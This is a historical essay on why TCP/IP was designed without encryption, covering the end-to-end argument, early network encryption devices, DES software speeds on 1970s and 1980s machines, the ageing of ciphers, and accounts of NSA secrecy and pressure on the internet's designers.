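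Something similar had recently happened at MIT, where several local networks used a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers assumed that this made transmission reliable, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted many of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old printed listings.

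Saltzer and colleagues saw a use for handling errors in the network, even though a final check of the whole file is what ensures that it is correct. If a network loses one packet in a hundred, independently of the others, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A file of 1,000 packets would need about 23,000 attempts on average. Checking smaller pieces along the way saves a great deal of time, and engineers can do that in the network or in the hosts, whichever is more efficient.

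### Encryption inside the network

The same paper gives three reasons why encryption by the network does not meet an application's needs. First, users have to trust the network with the keys. Second, the data is readable as it passes through the receiving computer to the right program. Third, the program still has to check that the message is authentic. A program that does its own encryption avoids all three problems, so Saltzer and colleagues saw no need for the network to encrypt all traffic automatically.

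The point about trust is stronger for an internet with many owners than it was for the ARPANET, where one agency paid for the switches. Exposure inside the receiving computer was a real danger at the time, because many people shared each large machine. But encryption by the network would still have stopped a wiretapper who had access only to a leased telephone circuit and not to the computer.

The need to check authenticity is the hardest of the three to answer. The ARPANET sent an acknowledgement when a message reached the destination host, but this was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the host had acted on the message. Similarly, verifying a computer's identity in the network does not establish which person or program is using it.

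The analogy with file transfer is weaker than it looks, though. If the application makes its own final check, a partly reliable network adds nothing to the correctness of a transfer. But partial secrecy from the network helps a great deal when the application provides none, as was the case with remote login and email on the early internet. Saltzer and colleagues describe what follows if the application encrypts, but they give no reason to expect that it will.

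The paper does give one reason to encrypt inside the network. An organisation may want to stop a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information that should stay inside the system. Encrypting everything as it enters the network helps prevent this, even with a crude method in which every host uses the same key, as long as the key changes often. The paper treats this as a complement to encryption by applications, because neither can replace the other.

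This minor concession matters for the ARPANET because the scheme would have hidden traffic from anyone tapping the lines, and the whole network would have needed only one shared key at a time instead of one for every pair of hosts. It would not have protected the hosts from one another, and an intruder who took the key from any host could have read all the traffic until the key was changed. The paper therefore sketches simple, partial protection for exactly the kind of network its critics have in mind, though it presents the scheme as a way to prevent leaks.

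The end-to-end argument probably does not explain why the designers left encryption out, so it is better as a judgement on the design than as an account of how people arrived at it. A draft by Saltzer (1980), with the same title as the later paper, is dated 17 April 1980, after the design period had ended. The idea was older. Saltzer and colleagues say that designers had used such arguments for years "with neither explicit recognition nor much conviction", and they credit Branstad with the first public discussion of the encryption case, in 1973. Cerf and Kahn could therefore have known it, but when Cerf and Clark later explained the omission, they talked about urgency, keys and expensive equipment.

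### Between the line and the program

Designers can encrypt at several points between the telephone line and the application. *Secure Communication Using Remote Procedure Calls*, a paper from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, considers these points layer by layer. In the form of link encryption it describes, all the machines on one network share a key. The shared key keeps out strangers but does not distinguish one machine on the network from another. When a message crosses several networks, a machine on any of them can intrude on it.

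End-to-end protection first becomes possible at the layer that addresses packets across networks, which is IP on the internet. In many systems, including Xerox's, it became practical only one layer higher, at the equivalent of TCP, where the software keeps enough information about each conversation to protect it.

Victor Voydock and Stephen Kent compared link protection with end-to-end protection in a 1983 survey, *Security Mechanisms in High-Level Network Protocols*. Link protection requires little change to the protocols, whereas end-to-end protection requires the hosts to do more of the work.

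TCP runs on the hosts. The designers decided that reliable delivery belonged at the endpoints and wrote a detailed standard for it that every host had to follow, so programmers did not each have to invent a way to recover lost packets. They could have standardized encryption in the same way, in TCP or just above it, without making the routers more complex. A strict reader of Saltzer and colleagues might object that TCP is not the application, so the data would still be readable on its way from TCP to the program. But that gap lies inside a single computer and is much smaller than the one the designers left, which exposed data along its whole path through the network.

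At MIT, work on endpoint encryption had moved beyond principle to design and testing two years before the design period ended. In *Encryption-Based Protection Protocols for Interactive User-Computer Communication*, a master's thesis partly sponsored by ARPA, Kent (1976) designed modules for a terminal and a host. They distributed keys, let the user and the host prove their identities to each other, detected altered messages, and resynchronized after a disruption. Kent reported on a test of the modules on Multics. His design covered one person's session with one computer, so it could not have been used in TCP without changes.

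A standard method also helps programs written without security in mind. Bradner (1995) made this case for the packet-level security standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body, was then preparing. Protecting every packet would let people safely use what he called "security-ignorant applications". If each application has to implement its own encryption, some programmers will make mistakes or not bother.

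The military put encryption between the network and the hosts, using a separate box called the Private Line Interface, which Bolt Beranek and Newman developed around 1973. Each box sat between a host and its switch, so the switch never held the readable message and the host did no encryption itself. The historians Quinn DuPont and Bradley Fidler call this arrangement "edge cryptography" in their history of the device, *Edge Cryptography and the Codevelopment of Computer Networks and Cybersecurity* (2017).

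Edge cryptography is incomplete by the standard of Saltzer and colleagues, because the last hop to the host is exposed and the encryption boxes can't provide a program with the identity of the user who sent a message. It does avoid the need to trust the network, since those who need protection can control the boxes and their keys. With the boxes, defence groups could use the civilian ARPANET without making universities adopt military procedures. These groups wanted the boxes despite the gaps, which is good evidence that incomplete protection can be worth having.

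In *Computer Security, Part 2*, his introduction to the journal issue that carried DuPont and Fidler's article, Yost says they show that the device also set a lasting pattern of keeping cryptographic tools at the edge of networks, including the internet. According to *Keyed In*, the arrangement similarly satisfied the defence users and shaped the place of security in later protocols. If so, edge cryptography may have weakened the demand for anything better, because the customers with the most to lose had their own solution and didn't need TCP/IP to provide one.

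### Which protections the endpoints can complete

"Security" covers several functions, so the end-to-end argument has to be tested on each one separately. The table sorts these functions by what two cooperating computers can do without help from the network.

| Protection | What the endpoints can do | What remains out of their reach |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Encrypt the contents | Hiding the destination from the routers |
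| Integrity | Detect altered messages and reject them | Preventing someone on the path from altering them |
| Authentication | Check that the other end holds the right key | Learning whose key it is without a trusted source |
| Truthful source addresses | Reject an impostor who lacks the key | Keeping a packet with a false address off the network |
| Availability | Discard unwanted packets on arrival | Freeing the line that those packets have filled |
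| Correct routes | Keep diverted messages unreadable | Correcting what the routers believe |

The argument works for confidentiality and integrity. Two hosts with the right keys can protect the contents of their messages even if an attacker controls every router between them. Hiding the addresses as well, as Baran planned, requires equipment inside the network. The hosts can also handle authentication, but they need a way to get the keys.

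Floods are harder for a host to defend against. It can recognise and discard unwanted packets, but only after they have used up the capacity of the line that leads to it. Legitimate packets may already have been dropped further back, at a router whose queue was full. Cryptography can make this worse, because checking a packet takes more work than ignoring it. Kent's protocols could detect that an intruder was denying service, which is useful but doesn't restore the host's connection.

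The receiver also lacks the information to detect a false source address, because it has only the address in the header. The first router can check that address against the customers on the line the packet came in on, but that information is lost a few networks later. Encryption would stop a forged packet from passing as a message from a trusted host, which would have defeated Morris's attack on remote login, but it would not stop an attacker from using a false address to make a third computer send its replies to a victim.

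Hosts have even less influence over false routes. Routers exchange information to determine where to send traffic, and hosts normally take no part. If a router falsely advertises the best path to a network, its neighbours may send it packets, which it can then drop. The two endpoints will notice that replies have stopped, and their encryption will keep the contents private, but their messages still won't arrive.

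Clark later accepted these limits. In *The end-to-end argument and application design* (2011), he and Marjory Blumenthal wrote that two endpoints that trust each other can use encryption to preserve integrity and prevent disclosure, but that preventing floods and attacks on the network's control mechanisms "can only be accomplished inside the network". The remark is in a footnote, but it comes from one of the people who first stated the end-to-end argument.

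"Only" may be slightly too strong. DARPA's *Edge-Directed Cyber Technologies for Reliable Mission Communication* describes a research programme that aimed to make communication withstand floods, misconfigured equipment and malicious code in network devices, using nothing but computers at the edge of the wide-area network. The stated aim was to mitigate such attacks as they happened, not to prevent them, and the description doesn't report results. Yoo, in a Princeton thesis, also works from the edge. Her systems strengthen control over incoming traffic and routes without support from networks that do not take part, but they rely on cooperation among those that do and on some cryptography inside the network. In this work, "edge" means equipment at the network's boundary, which is still part of the network as far as a program on a host is concerned.

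So the end-to-end argument justifies leaving encryption of message contents out of the routers, but not out of the hosts' standard software, since under that argument encryption belongs in the hosts. It also doesn't justify the missing check on source addresses, which the endpoints could never have made. Blumenthal and Clark wrote in an earlier article, *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (2001), that an end-to-end argument isn't appropriate where a requirement can be met only inside the network.

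A defender could answer that every extra duty for the routers would have made the network less general. Blumenthal and Clark say that a simple core costs less, is easier to upgrade, and can carry a new application without any change to the routers. These benefits are a strong argument against a network that inspects the contents of messages, but a much weaker one against a source-address check, which does not depend on which application sent the packet. Kahn's rule that no network should have to change internally did not rule out such a check either, at least in principle, because the gateways between networks were part of the new design.

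### When the endpoints are the problem

The original paper's examples assume that both ends want to cooperate, as when both ends of a file transfer want the file to arrive. Blumenthal and Clark later pointed out this assumption. By 2001, they saw less and less reason to expect such cooperation, since the public had joined the network and brought a wider range of motives. Either party to a conversation can end it, but the target of a flood of traffic can't stop it by refusing to respond. Where unwanted traffic clogs the network, Blumenthal and Clark thought it might be necessary to block some of it inside the network.

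Spam falls between these cases. The recipient's computer can delete it after delivery, as a simple end-to-end approach would suggest, but by then the spam has already used the recipient's time and network capacity.

A device in the middle of the network can protect computers only if their traffic passes through it and it can see enough of that traffic to make a decision. When the endpoints encrypt their traffic, the device can no longer see enough. Clark and Blumenthal report that some people used the spread of malicious software as an argument against end-to-end encryption, because it makes harmful material harder for service providers to filter. A network designed in 1978 to encrypt everything would therefore have made some later defences more difficult. Leaving traffic readable also carries a risk, because a device that can read traffic to remove viruses can also read it for a government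 or an employer. Blumenthal and Clark observed in 2001 that proposals to add functions to the network were by then as likely to be hostile to its users as helpful, a concern close to Diffie's fear of a network built for command and control.

In 2011, Clark and Blumenthal proposed replacing "end-to-end" with "trust-to-trust". They argued that a function belongs wherever the people communicating can trust something to perform it properly, which need not be on their own computers. For example, a user may prefer to have a mail server check for spam and viruses. The server sees mail to many recipients, so it can recognise spam more easily, and it can stop a virus before it reaches a computer with a weakness its owner can't repair. Clark and Blumenthal count the server as part of the user's end of the conversation if the user chose it.

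This places new demands on application designers. The user has to keep control of the choice, which can be hard. Clark and Blumenthal mention hotels that redirect a guest's outgoing mail to their own server, usually to be helpful. An application can use cryptography to confirm which server it has reached and to encrypt the parts of a message that the server doesn't need to read. Clark and Blumenthal also want applications to work in several ways, from open communication between friends to dealings between strangers through a third party that both trust.

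The revision fits the modern internet better than the original, but it gives designers less guidance. Once a server in the middle can count as an "end", almost any arrangement can satisfy the principle, as long as somebody chose it freely. Clark and Blumenthal accept that the principle is a preference that designers have to test against the facts. A designer applying it in the 1970s would have had to decide whom an ARPANET user could reasonably trust to encrypt a message, and that might have been the network's operator.

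The approach also depends on the condition of the user's own computer. Cerf has said that the computers on the network were meant to defend themselves. This follows from the end-to-end argument, since computers must provide their own security if the network doesn't provide it. The usual reply is that they couldn't. Blumenthal and Clark doubted in 2001 that it was enough for each computer to protect itself, and pointed out that placing functions at the endpoints gives ordinary people more software to install, configure and maintain.

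Ten years later, Clark and Blumenthal called users' loss of trust in their own computers the most corrosive problem for the end-to-end argument, worse than any service placed in the network. Malicious software can read a message before the computer encrypts it. Moving the work to a well-run server doesn't fully solve this, because the user still has to type on some device, and a program that records keystrokes there can defeat the arrangement even if the device does little else.

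This may have been hard to foresee in the 1970s, when hosts were large machines with professional staff. Cerf's expectation was far more reasonable for those computers than for a home PC. But Metcalfe reported break-ins on such machines as early as December 1973.

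## Whether the machines and ciphers of the 1970s and 1980s were good enough

The end-to-end argument implies that encryption belongs in the hosts, which then need enough processor time to do it. Clark remembered encryption as coming in separate, expensive boxes. The ordinary encryption software of the time was slow enough to make such boxes seem necessary, but it was much slower than it had to be.

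### DES in software

DES encrypts data in blocks of 64 bits. Each block goes through 16 rounds, and every round copies, rearranges and substitutes small groups of bits. On a dedicated chip, rearranging bits takes only wiring. A general-purpose processor handles whole words and has to extract the bits from them, which makes DES awkward to run in software.

The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that Digital Equipment Corporation introduced in 1977, is a convenient machine for comparison. Bishop (1988), in *An Application of a Fast Data Encryption Standard Implementation*, timed the DES routine supplied with Unix on a VAX at 27.9 milliseconds per block, or about 2,300 bits per second. A typical ARPANET line carried 50,000 bits per second, so encrypting enough data to fill one line would have taken 22 VAXes doing nothing else. Most models of the PDP-11, the 16-bit minicomputer that preceded the VAX,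 were even slower.

In *DES encryption with encrypt(3C)*, a message to a Unix discussion group, Shankland (1984) reported that a VAX needed four to five seconds of processor time to encrypt each kilobyte with DES. Keeping up with a 1,200 bit/s modem would take about 60% of its processor time. He thought DES was probably safe enough for most purposes but needed more computing power than many sites could spare.

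Most of the delay came from the way the program was written. The Unix routine stored each bit in a separate byte and moved the bits one at a time. Bishop's version packed them into words, merged several steps into one, and looked up results in precomputed tables. On the same VAX, it took 2.3 milliseconds per block, or about 28,000 bits per second, which was 12 times faster. Some of the tables filled 128 kilobytes or more, at least twice what a PDP-11 program could address at once, although smaller tables worked about as well on the VAX. Bishop wrote in C so the program would run on many machines, and he estimated that assembly language could save up to another 40% of the time.

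*Efficient hardware and software implementations for the DES* (Davio, Desmedt and colleagues, 1985) claimed a much higher speed, about 150,000 bits per second on a VAX without special hardware. The paper is a three-page summary with no table of timings. Bishop's figure of 28,000 is safer than this optimistic one because it is based on detailed measurements. He estimated that assembly language would close only part of the gap between them.

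Both papers came too late for the designers of TCP/IP. But the fast methods needed no new hardware, and a 1976 experiment suggests what good programming could already do. Kent ran his test on Multics, using an assembly-language version of Lucifer that was already available there. Lucifer was an IBM cipher from which DES descended. The program encrypted a 128-bit block in about four milliseconds, a rate of about 32,000 bits per second. The whole system was much slower. It could drive a terminal at 1,200 bits per second but not at 2,400, and Kent attributed most of the noticeable delay to how Multics scheduled the several processes in his test. Multics also ran on a large and costly mainframe, so the result is little guide to what a small site could have done.

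### A long packet and a single keystroke

A 1,000-byte packet is 8,000 bits, or 125 DES blocks. It takes 160 milliseconds to send over a 50 kbit/s line and 0.8 milliseconds over a 10 Mbit/s local network of the 1980s.

| Method | Bits per second | Time to encrypt 1,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| VAX, standard Unix routine | 2,300 | 3.5 seconds |
| VAX, fast C program of 1988 | 28,000 | 285 ms |
| Multics, Lucifer in assembly language, 1976 | 32,000 | 252 ms |
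| Sun 3/50 workstation, fast C program of 1988 | 76,000 | 105 ms |
| VAX, the claim of 1984 | 150,000 | 53 ms |
| Microprocessor with a DES chip, estimate of 1976 | 640,000 | 12.5 ms |

The receiver takes just as long to decrypt the packet, and computing a check value with DES roughly doubles the work at each end. Bishop warned that his machines carried different loads, so comparisons between them are rough, but the differences are large enough to be meaningful anyway. Encryption with the standard routine took 22 times as long as transmission over an ARPANET line, while good software brought the two times to the same order of magnitude. Every method in the table, including the chip, was too slow to keep up with a 10 Mbit/s network.

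A single host did not have to fill a line, though. Suppose a VAX sent and received an average of 5,000 bits per second over the day. Encrypting all that traffic would have used about 18% of the processor with Bishop's program, and would have needed more than two processors with the Unix routine. A site that encrypted only passwords and private mail would have needed far less processor time.

Securing keystrokes raises a different problem, because the security data is large relative to the packet. When a user logs in to a distant host, each character may travel in its own packet, with 20 bytes of IP header, 20 bytes of TCP header and one byte of data. Security might add 24 bytes, for example eight to identify the key and number the packet, eight for a random starting value and eight for a check value. The packet would then grow from 41 bytes to 65, or by 59%, while the same 24 bytes would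 add only 2.4% to the 1,000-byte packet.

On a 50 kbit/s line, the longer packet takes 10.4 milliseconds instead of 6.6, a difference no typist would notice. But the line's capacity falls from 152 packets per second to 96. Kent's own format also lost capacity, because security fields took up 25% to 35% of every 64-bit block. He pointed out that people type too slowly to fill their own connection, but thought the loss might matter on a shared one, such as a host's link to the ARPANET.

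Someone typing to a distant host would have noticed the delay from encryption, at least with slow software. The TCP header and the character fit in three DES blocks, so encrypting them takes three DES operations, and computing a check value takes three more. The host echoes the character back to the screen, so each keystroke sends two packets, and both machines must process each one. That makes 24 operations per keystroke, which add 55 milliseconds at 2.3 milliseconds per block, or two-thirds of a second at 27.9.

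### Chips and what surrounded them

Kent expected production systems to encrypt in hardware. He called the delays from software encryption in his test "unacceptably long" and proposed adding a hardware instruction to the host, which he assumed would process a block in 5 to 50 microseconds. The terminal would have a microprocessor and an encryption chip, and would take about 100 microseconds per block, including the checks. These projections were reasonable because the government had chosen a cipher that fitted on a single chip.

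One estimate from around 1978 put the price of such a chip at $10. Yet Clark's boxes were expensive, and in 1984 Davio and colleagues still described the available hardware as "expensive or slow, and limited". The chip was probably the cheap part, since a working device also needed a processor, connections to the host and the network, somewhere to keep the keys, and a way to load them. In the later 1980s Anderson and Rangan, at Berkeley, expected new hardware to encrypt at 10 to 100 Mbit/s, but noted that engineers were giving less attention to the interface around it. The interface mattered because a fast chip is of little use if the host takes too long to pass it the data.

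Some customers had to use encryption hardware, however good the software was. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, uses such as electronic funds transfer required a certified implementation of DES, and software could not be certified.

The price of encryption devices also depended on the designers' choices. Kent argued that cheap terminal devices would come only after someone had standardised both a cipher and the protocols for using it, so that one device would work with any host. DES became the standard cipher in 1977. If TCP/IP had included the protocols, manufacturers would have had a reason to mass-produce the devices. High prices in 1984 were therefore partly a result of leaving encryption out, and can't fully explain that decision.

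### The time for a public-key operation

Public-key methods use much larger numbers than DES. In Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key, each side raises a number to a secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. If the prime has *b* bits, this takes at most 2*b* multiplications, each followed by a division to find the remainder.

A 32-bit computer has to do these multiplications in pieces. A 512-bit number fills 16 words, so multiplying two of them takes 16 × 16 = 256 small multiplications, and finding the remainder takes about as many again. At that rate, 1,024 multiplications take about 524,000 small steps. If a VAX spent 10 microseconds on each step, including the additions, the operation would take about five seconds. RSA decryption with numbers of that length would take about as long. This is an estimate from counting steps, and clever programming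 could cut the time severalfold.

Five seconds is 17 times as long as Bishop's program would need to encrypt the 1,000-byte packet. But two hosts would do the five-second calculation only once to agree on a key, and could then use DES with that key for hours. The delay would be easy to tolerate in a nightly mail transfer, but not in a short query to a host that the sender had never contacted before. By the same count, the 200-bit numbers used in an example from the late 1970s would take less than half a second, although engineers who chose them would have had to replace them sooner.

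### Four encryption devices

The strongest evidence about what was feasible comes from devices that people built. The first was the Private Line Interface, which Bolt Beranek and Newman designed to sit between a host and its switch and give users the equivalent of a leased private line through the ARPANET. From 1975, the NSA approved it for limited use with classified data.

The box held a military cipher machine, the KG-34. Cerf (2018) was "not absolutely sure", but he thought the box behaved exactly like an ordinary switch to the host. If he was right, nobody had to rewrite the host's software. *Yasha Levine's Surveillance Valley* (Ricker, 2018) quotes an exchange in which Cerf recalled that, with suitable keys, the device could carry at least top secret traffic.

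This protection was bulky and inflexible. According to Bolt Beranek and Newman's *Specifications for the Interconnection of a Host and an IMP* (1978 revision), the firm built the device on the Pluribus, a multiprocessor computer that took up one or more equipment racks when it served as a switch. About ten pages of the manual cover cable entry and conduit, presumably because the cable between host and box carried readable secrets. People also had to load the keys by hand. Two hosts could exchange encrypted messages only if their boxes held matching keys, so the users formed closed groups. Ricker remarks that sending a file from a protected host to an ordinary machine at MIT wouldn't have worked.

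*Private line interface development. Packet network security* (1976), one of the same firm's quarterly reports, shows that by November 1976 it was also working on end-to-end security for packet networks. Between 1975 and 1980 the firm built a prototype called Black-Crypto-Red with the Collins Radio division of Rockwell. In military usage, "red" wiring carries readable data, "black" wiring carries encrypted data, and the cryptography sits between them. The prototype was the first network security system to support TCP/IP, in a version earlier than the one specified in 1981.

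Unlike its predecessor, Black-Crypto-Red used a public cipher, DES, and obtained its keys automatically from a key distribution centre. It ran DES on the first chips that the National Bureau of Standards validated. The device left the IP header unencrypted, so it could send encrypted packets across an internet of ordinary networks.

So before the 1981 specification came out, a small team had shown that hosts could have end-to-end encryption over TCP/IP, with a public cipher and without couriers. This is much better evidence for the critics than Auerbach's recollection of classified work at SDC. But Black-Crypto-Red remained an experiment, and a working prototype does not show that a few hundred sites could have bought, installed and maintained the device.

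The next device in regular service, Bolt Beranek and Newman's Internet Private Line Interface, still needed keying by hand, although automatic keying had worked in the laboratory by 1980. It updated the original for the new TCP/IP and a newer cipher machine, the KG-84. The firm intended it for the military's Defense Data Network and for ARPA's packet radios. Its manual keying suggests that an automatic system was harder to trust than to build.

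Blacker shows how long it could take to build a system that could be trusted. The NSA sponsored it, SDC wrote the software and Burroughs made the hardware. The first programme began in the late 1970s, but devices reached the field only in the late 1980s, under a second programme. The goal was an A1 rating, the government's highest grade of assurance, for a system that kept several levels of classified data apart. A university network did not need that, so Blacker's ten years are a poor guide to how long a simpler civilian device would have taken. They do show that a prototype in 1980 would not necessarily have meant a finished product in 1981.

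### How the ciphers aged

A cipher such as DES that was good enough in 1978 might not have stayed so. DES has 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion. An attacker with one encrypted block whose contents are known can try every key until one fits. By 1979 cryptographers had sketched a machine that could do this in about a day, using a million chips that each tested a million keys per second. They estimated its cost at $20 million and expected the price to fall to $200,000 within ten years.

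The government had looked at the same threat in 1976, when the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on designing a machine to find DES keys. Speakers expected the number of logic gates on a chip to rise from about 3,000 in 1975 to about 250,000 in 1981. Whatever the speakers concluded about DES in the short run, it was openly known that attacks would become easier over time.

A digital-rights group eventually built such a machine, the DES Cracker, and published its full design (EFF 1998). In 1999, researchers factored a 512-bit number, which broke RSA keys of that length. If a network had fixed DES and 512-bit RSA in its standards in 1978, both ciphers would have been broken about 20 years later. Anyone who had stored the network's encrypted traffic could then have started to read it.

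Better programming also weakens some protections, even on the same hardware. Unix scrambled passwords by running DES 25 times, which helped deter guessing by making each guess slow. On a VAX, the standard routine took about five hours to test 25,000 words against one password, while Bishop's program took 17 minutes.

But DES lasted 20 years, which is a long time for a first attempt. Even a cipher that a million-chip machine could break would have kept passwords from a student recording traffic on a campus network in 1990. Most internet traffic had no encryption at all, so DES would have been an improvement. The greater danger was building DES so deeply into the network that nobody could remove it.

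Replaceable ciphers would have avoided that danger, and Kent had already shown that they could work. He designed his protocols for DES but tested them with Lucifer, which has blocks twice as long. He knew that a search through every key might be practical against DES and not against Lucifer. He also discussed a suggestion to run data through two DES chips with separate keys, and said that his protocol could carry the second key with a simple extension. (Cryptographers later found that two passes add much less strength than the doubled key suggests, and engineers settled on three.)

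To make a cipher replaceable, designers put a field in each message, or in the exchange that opens a conversation, that identifies the cipher and the key. They also allow for keys and blocks of different lengths. The field takes only a byte or two. Switching ciphers is harder, because a host can't drop the old cipher until everyone it talks to has the new one, and any chip that performs only DES has to be discarded. While both ciphers remain in use, an attacker may interfere with the opening exchange so that two hosts choose the weaker one, unless they authenticate that exchange.

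There was also no other officially approved public cipher to switch to. Smid and Branstad wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard* in 1988 that DES was still the only publicly available cipher the US government had endorsed. A field for choosing a cipher would have had only one approved value for at least its first ten years.

Faster computers made up for some of this, because they helped attackers search for keys but also let defenders use longer ones. Doubling the length of an RSA key makes decryption take about eight times as long, which would have been a serious burden on a VAX. By the mid-1990s, however, a PC with a 100 MHz Pentium encrypted DES blocks about 360 times as fast as Bishop's program had on the VAX. The ageing of ciphers was a good reason not to fix the choice of cipher in 1978, but it does little to justify leaving encryption out.

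### The answer for each period

Between 1973 and 1978 the equipment was not good enough to encrypt everything. DES became a standard only in 1977, and the devices approved for military use filled racks and needed keys loaded by hand. Smaller protections were practical by the end of the period. The login scheme that Bellovin described, in which both sides encrypt a random number, requires encrypting only one or two blocks. Even the slow Unix routine would have finished that in under 60 milliseconds. Reserving space in the headers for a key number and a check value would have taken no processor time.

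Whether the technology of 1978 to 1983 was good enough depends on who would have paid for encryption hardware. Most hosts could not have encrypted all their traffic in software with the programs available. Black-Crypto-Red worked by 1980, and Postel expected only about 250 hosts on the ARPANET at the switchover to TCP/IP, so the network would have needed hundreds of devices. The Defense Department could plausibly have bought that many, though three years would have been a tight schedule. The technology could easily have supported a standard that made encryption optional at first, with hardware for the sites that needed it most.

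After 1983 slow machines became a steadily weaker reason not to encrypt, and by about the mid-1980s they were no longer a good reason to send passwords and mail across the country unencrypted. By 1988 an ordinary Sun workstation with good software could encrypt faster than an ARPANET line could transmit. Local networks were the exception for some years because they ran at 10 Mbit/s, far faster than software could encrypt. *A High-speed DES Implementation for Network Applications* (Eberle, 1992) describes a DES chip from Digital Equipment's research laboratory for 1 Gbit/s links, and the 100 MHz Pentium could encrypt at 10 Mbit/s in software if it did nothing else.

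## What secrecy, export law and patents prevented

By 1980 a small team had encrypted TCP/IP traffic with a public cipher, so slow machines cannot be the whole reason the internet went without encryption. Many people blame the US government, particularly the NSA, but for different things. Some say that the NSA kept its own technology secret, which Cerf confirms from experience. Others say that it told DARPA to leave security out of TCP/IP, but that is hearsay. A broader complaint, for which there is documentary evidence, is that export rules, secrecy orders and pressure on standards discouraged anyone who might have supplied encryption.

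### What Cerf could not share

In *Vint Cerf*, a 2009 interview in Scientific American, Cerf said that in 1973 "the only cryptographic technology we could get our hands on was classified". He was already working with the NSA on a secured version of the internet but couldn't tell his friends about it. He said much the same in an online interview in April 2014. *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start*, a Slashdot post by chicksdaddy, reported the remark under a headline ending "If Not For the NSA".

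The headline goes further than Cerf did. He described a secret he had to keep, and nothing in his quoted remarks suggests that anyone asked him to leave encryption out of the public protocols. Readers of the post pointed out that the tools wouldn't have existed without the NSA, which had developed them. One commenter was evidently Karl Auerbach, since he said he had worked on TCP security with David Kaufman at SDC in 1974. He rejected the headline too, and wrote that some of SDC's work on secure systems was classified but "much was not". That is hard to reconcile with his statement in 2022 that the group could publish none of it.

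*The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, a 2013 Scientific American blog post, reports another interview with Cerf, who dated his work with the NSA to 1975 and called the timing "a sad story". By his account, the equipment for encrypting packets was classified, and Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper was speculative mathematics. He and his colleagues then standardised the protocols in 1978, just before a practical public version of RSA came out. The interviewer admits that he didn't trace the history in detail. But Scientific American had already described RSA in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to its inventors at MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history of the dispute for Stanford's magazine. In 1978 anyone could read how RSA worked, although nobody could yet buy a product that used it.

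DES is a bigger problem for Cerf's account. He told Feldman that the classified machines were built for lines that transmit continuously, and that they encrypted data with a long stream of key material. Packets can arrive out of order, so each one needed a "message indicator" to identify which part of the stream to use. DES suited packets better, and Cerf's own programme used it in Black-Crypto-Red. Secrecy therefore explains why he could not offer the open network a cipher in 1975, but not why TCP/IP still had none in 1981, four years after DES became a public standard.

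Secrecy also slowed the people working on the theory. Diffie told Feldman that when he visited IBM's research laboratory in the mid-1970s, the head of the mathematics department said he could tell Diffie nothing because of a secrecy order. In Britain, James Ellis of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ had the idea of public-key cryptography in 1969, and his colleague Clifford Cocks worked out essentially the RSA method in 1973. This work was probably the most valuable thing that secrecy kept from the internet's designers. If GCHQ had published it, Cerf and Kahn could have read about it while they were writing their first paper.

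### Whether the NSA warned DARPA off

The most serious accusation comes from David Reed, the MIT researcher who drafted an alternative to the first TCP proposal and later co-wrote the end-to-end paper. In April 2001 he told a mailing list that one of IP's two biggest flaws was the "NSA-forced lack of end-to-end encryption". In a 2002 blog post that Boing Boing excerpted, he wrote that quite a few of the early designers came from computer security research and did their best to make the architecture secure. But he said the NSA "(I am told)" let DARPA know that it would take a very negative view of any attempt to put security mechanisms into TCP/IP.

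Reed saw the designers' efforts himself, but his wording shows that he heard about the warning from someone else. He said it came at about the time the inventors of RSA received a threatening letter from a senior military official. In the well-documented letter from that period, an NSA employee named J. A. Meyer complained to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about Hellman's papers, among others. If Reed was thinking of that letter, he misremembered both the sender and the recipient.

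Atkinson (2001), who had written early drafts of what became IPsec, answered the mailing-list message the same day in *Reed's views*. He pointed out that the Defense Department had developed a protocol, SP3D, "precisely to support end-to-end encryption of IP", and had deployed it in the 1980s. Deployment was limited because the cost was high and the threats were different then. Both men could be right, since a government can want encryption for its own networks but not for everybody else's, and a 1980s project doesn't show what the NSA told DARPA in the 1970s.

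Black-Crypto-Red is harder to reconcile with Reed's story. In *Network Encryption*, a collection of engineers' recollections from 1996 and later, Stephen Kent writes that DARPA funded the device between 1975 and 1980, and that its developers tested its performance at length in 1980 and 1981 before retiring it. So DARPA was paying for encryption over TCP/IP in the same years that the NSA was supposedly telling it not to. If there was a warning, it must have been narrower than the one Reed describes, perhaps against making encryption part of the open standard.

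*A Flaw In The Design* (Timberg, 2015), a Washington Post article based on interviews with the designers, supports this narrower version. Timberg writes that Cerf and Kahn considered requiring encryption in TCP/IP but gave up as the 1970s ended, "bowing to what they considered insurmountable barriers". The barriers he lists are heavy computing demands, the difficulty of distributing keys, export restrictions, and the NSA's attitude. According to Cerf, the agency was enthusiastic about secure packet networks for the military but had serious reservations about encryption on public or commercial networks.

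This is better evidence than Reed's because it comes from the person who ran the programme, though mostly in a journalist's paraphrase. It doesn't show how much each barrier mattered, and it is evidence of reservations rather than a prohibition. Cerf told Timberg he still wished that he and Kahn had been able to build encryption in, but four years later he said that doing so at the launch would not have been a good idea. His memory of events is probably more reliable than his account of why he acted as he did.

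In *5 milestones that created the internet*, Shackelford states flatly that the US intelligence community objected to Cerf and Kahn's proposal. His evidence is that Cerf "hinted at it" in a co-written 1983 paper. A hint would be weak evidence, even though the paper is much closer to the events than the interviews are.

None of these accounts cites a letter, a memo or the minutes of a meeting, but the NSA could apply pressure without leaving much of a record. Corrigan-Gibbs, citing a declassified NSA history, reports that after the public dispute over Hellman's papers, the agency's director got the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. The Defense Department also funded the internet's designers, so a quiet conversation might have been enough. The best reason to doubt Reed's version is that Cerf doesn't mention a warning in any of these interviews. He and Kahn were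 the obvious people at DARPA to warn, and he has talked freely for years about his work with the NSA and has described its reservations.

### Publishing a cipher and exporting one

US law classed cryptography as a munition. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the rules also covered technical data about controlled items. Officials applied them even to open scientific meetings inside the United States, on the grounds that foreigners in the audience might take the data home.

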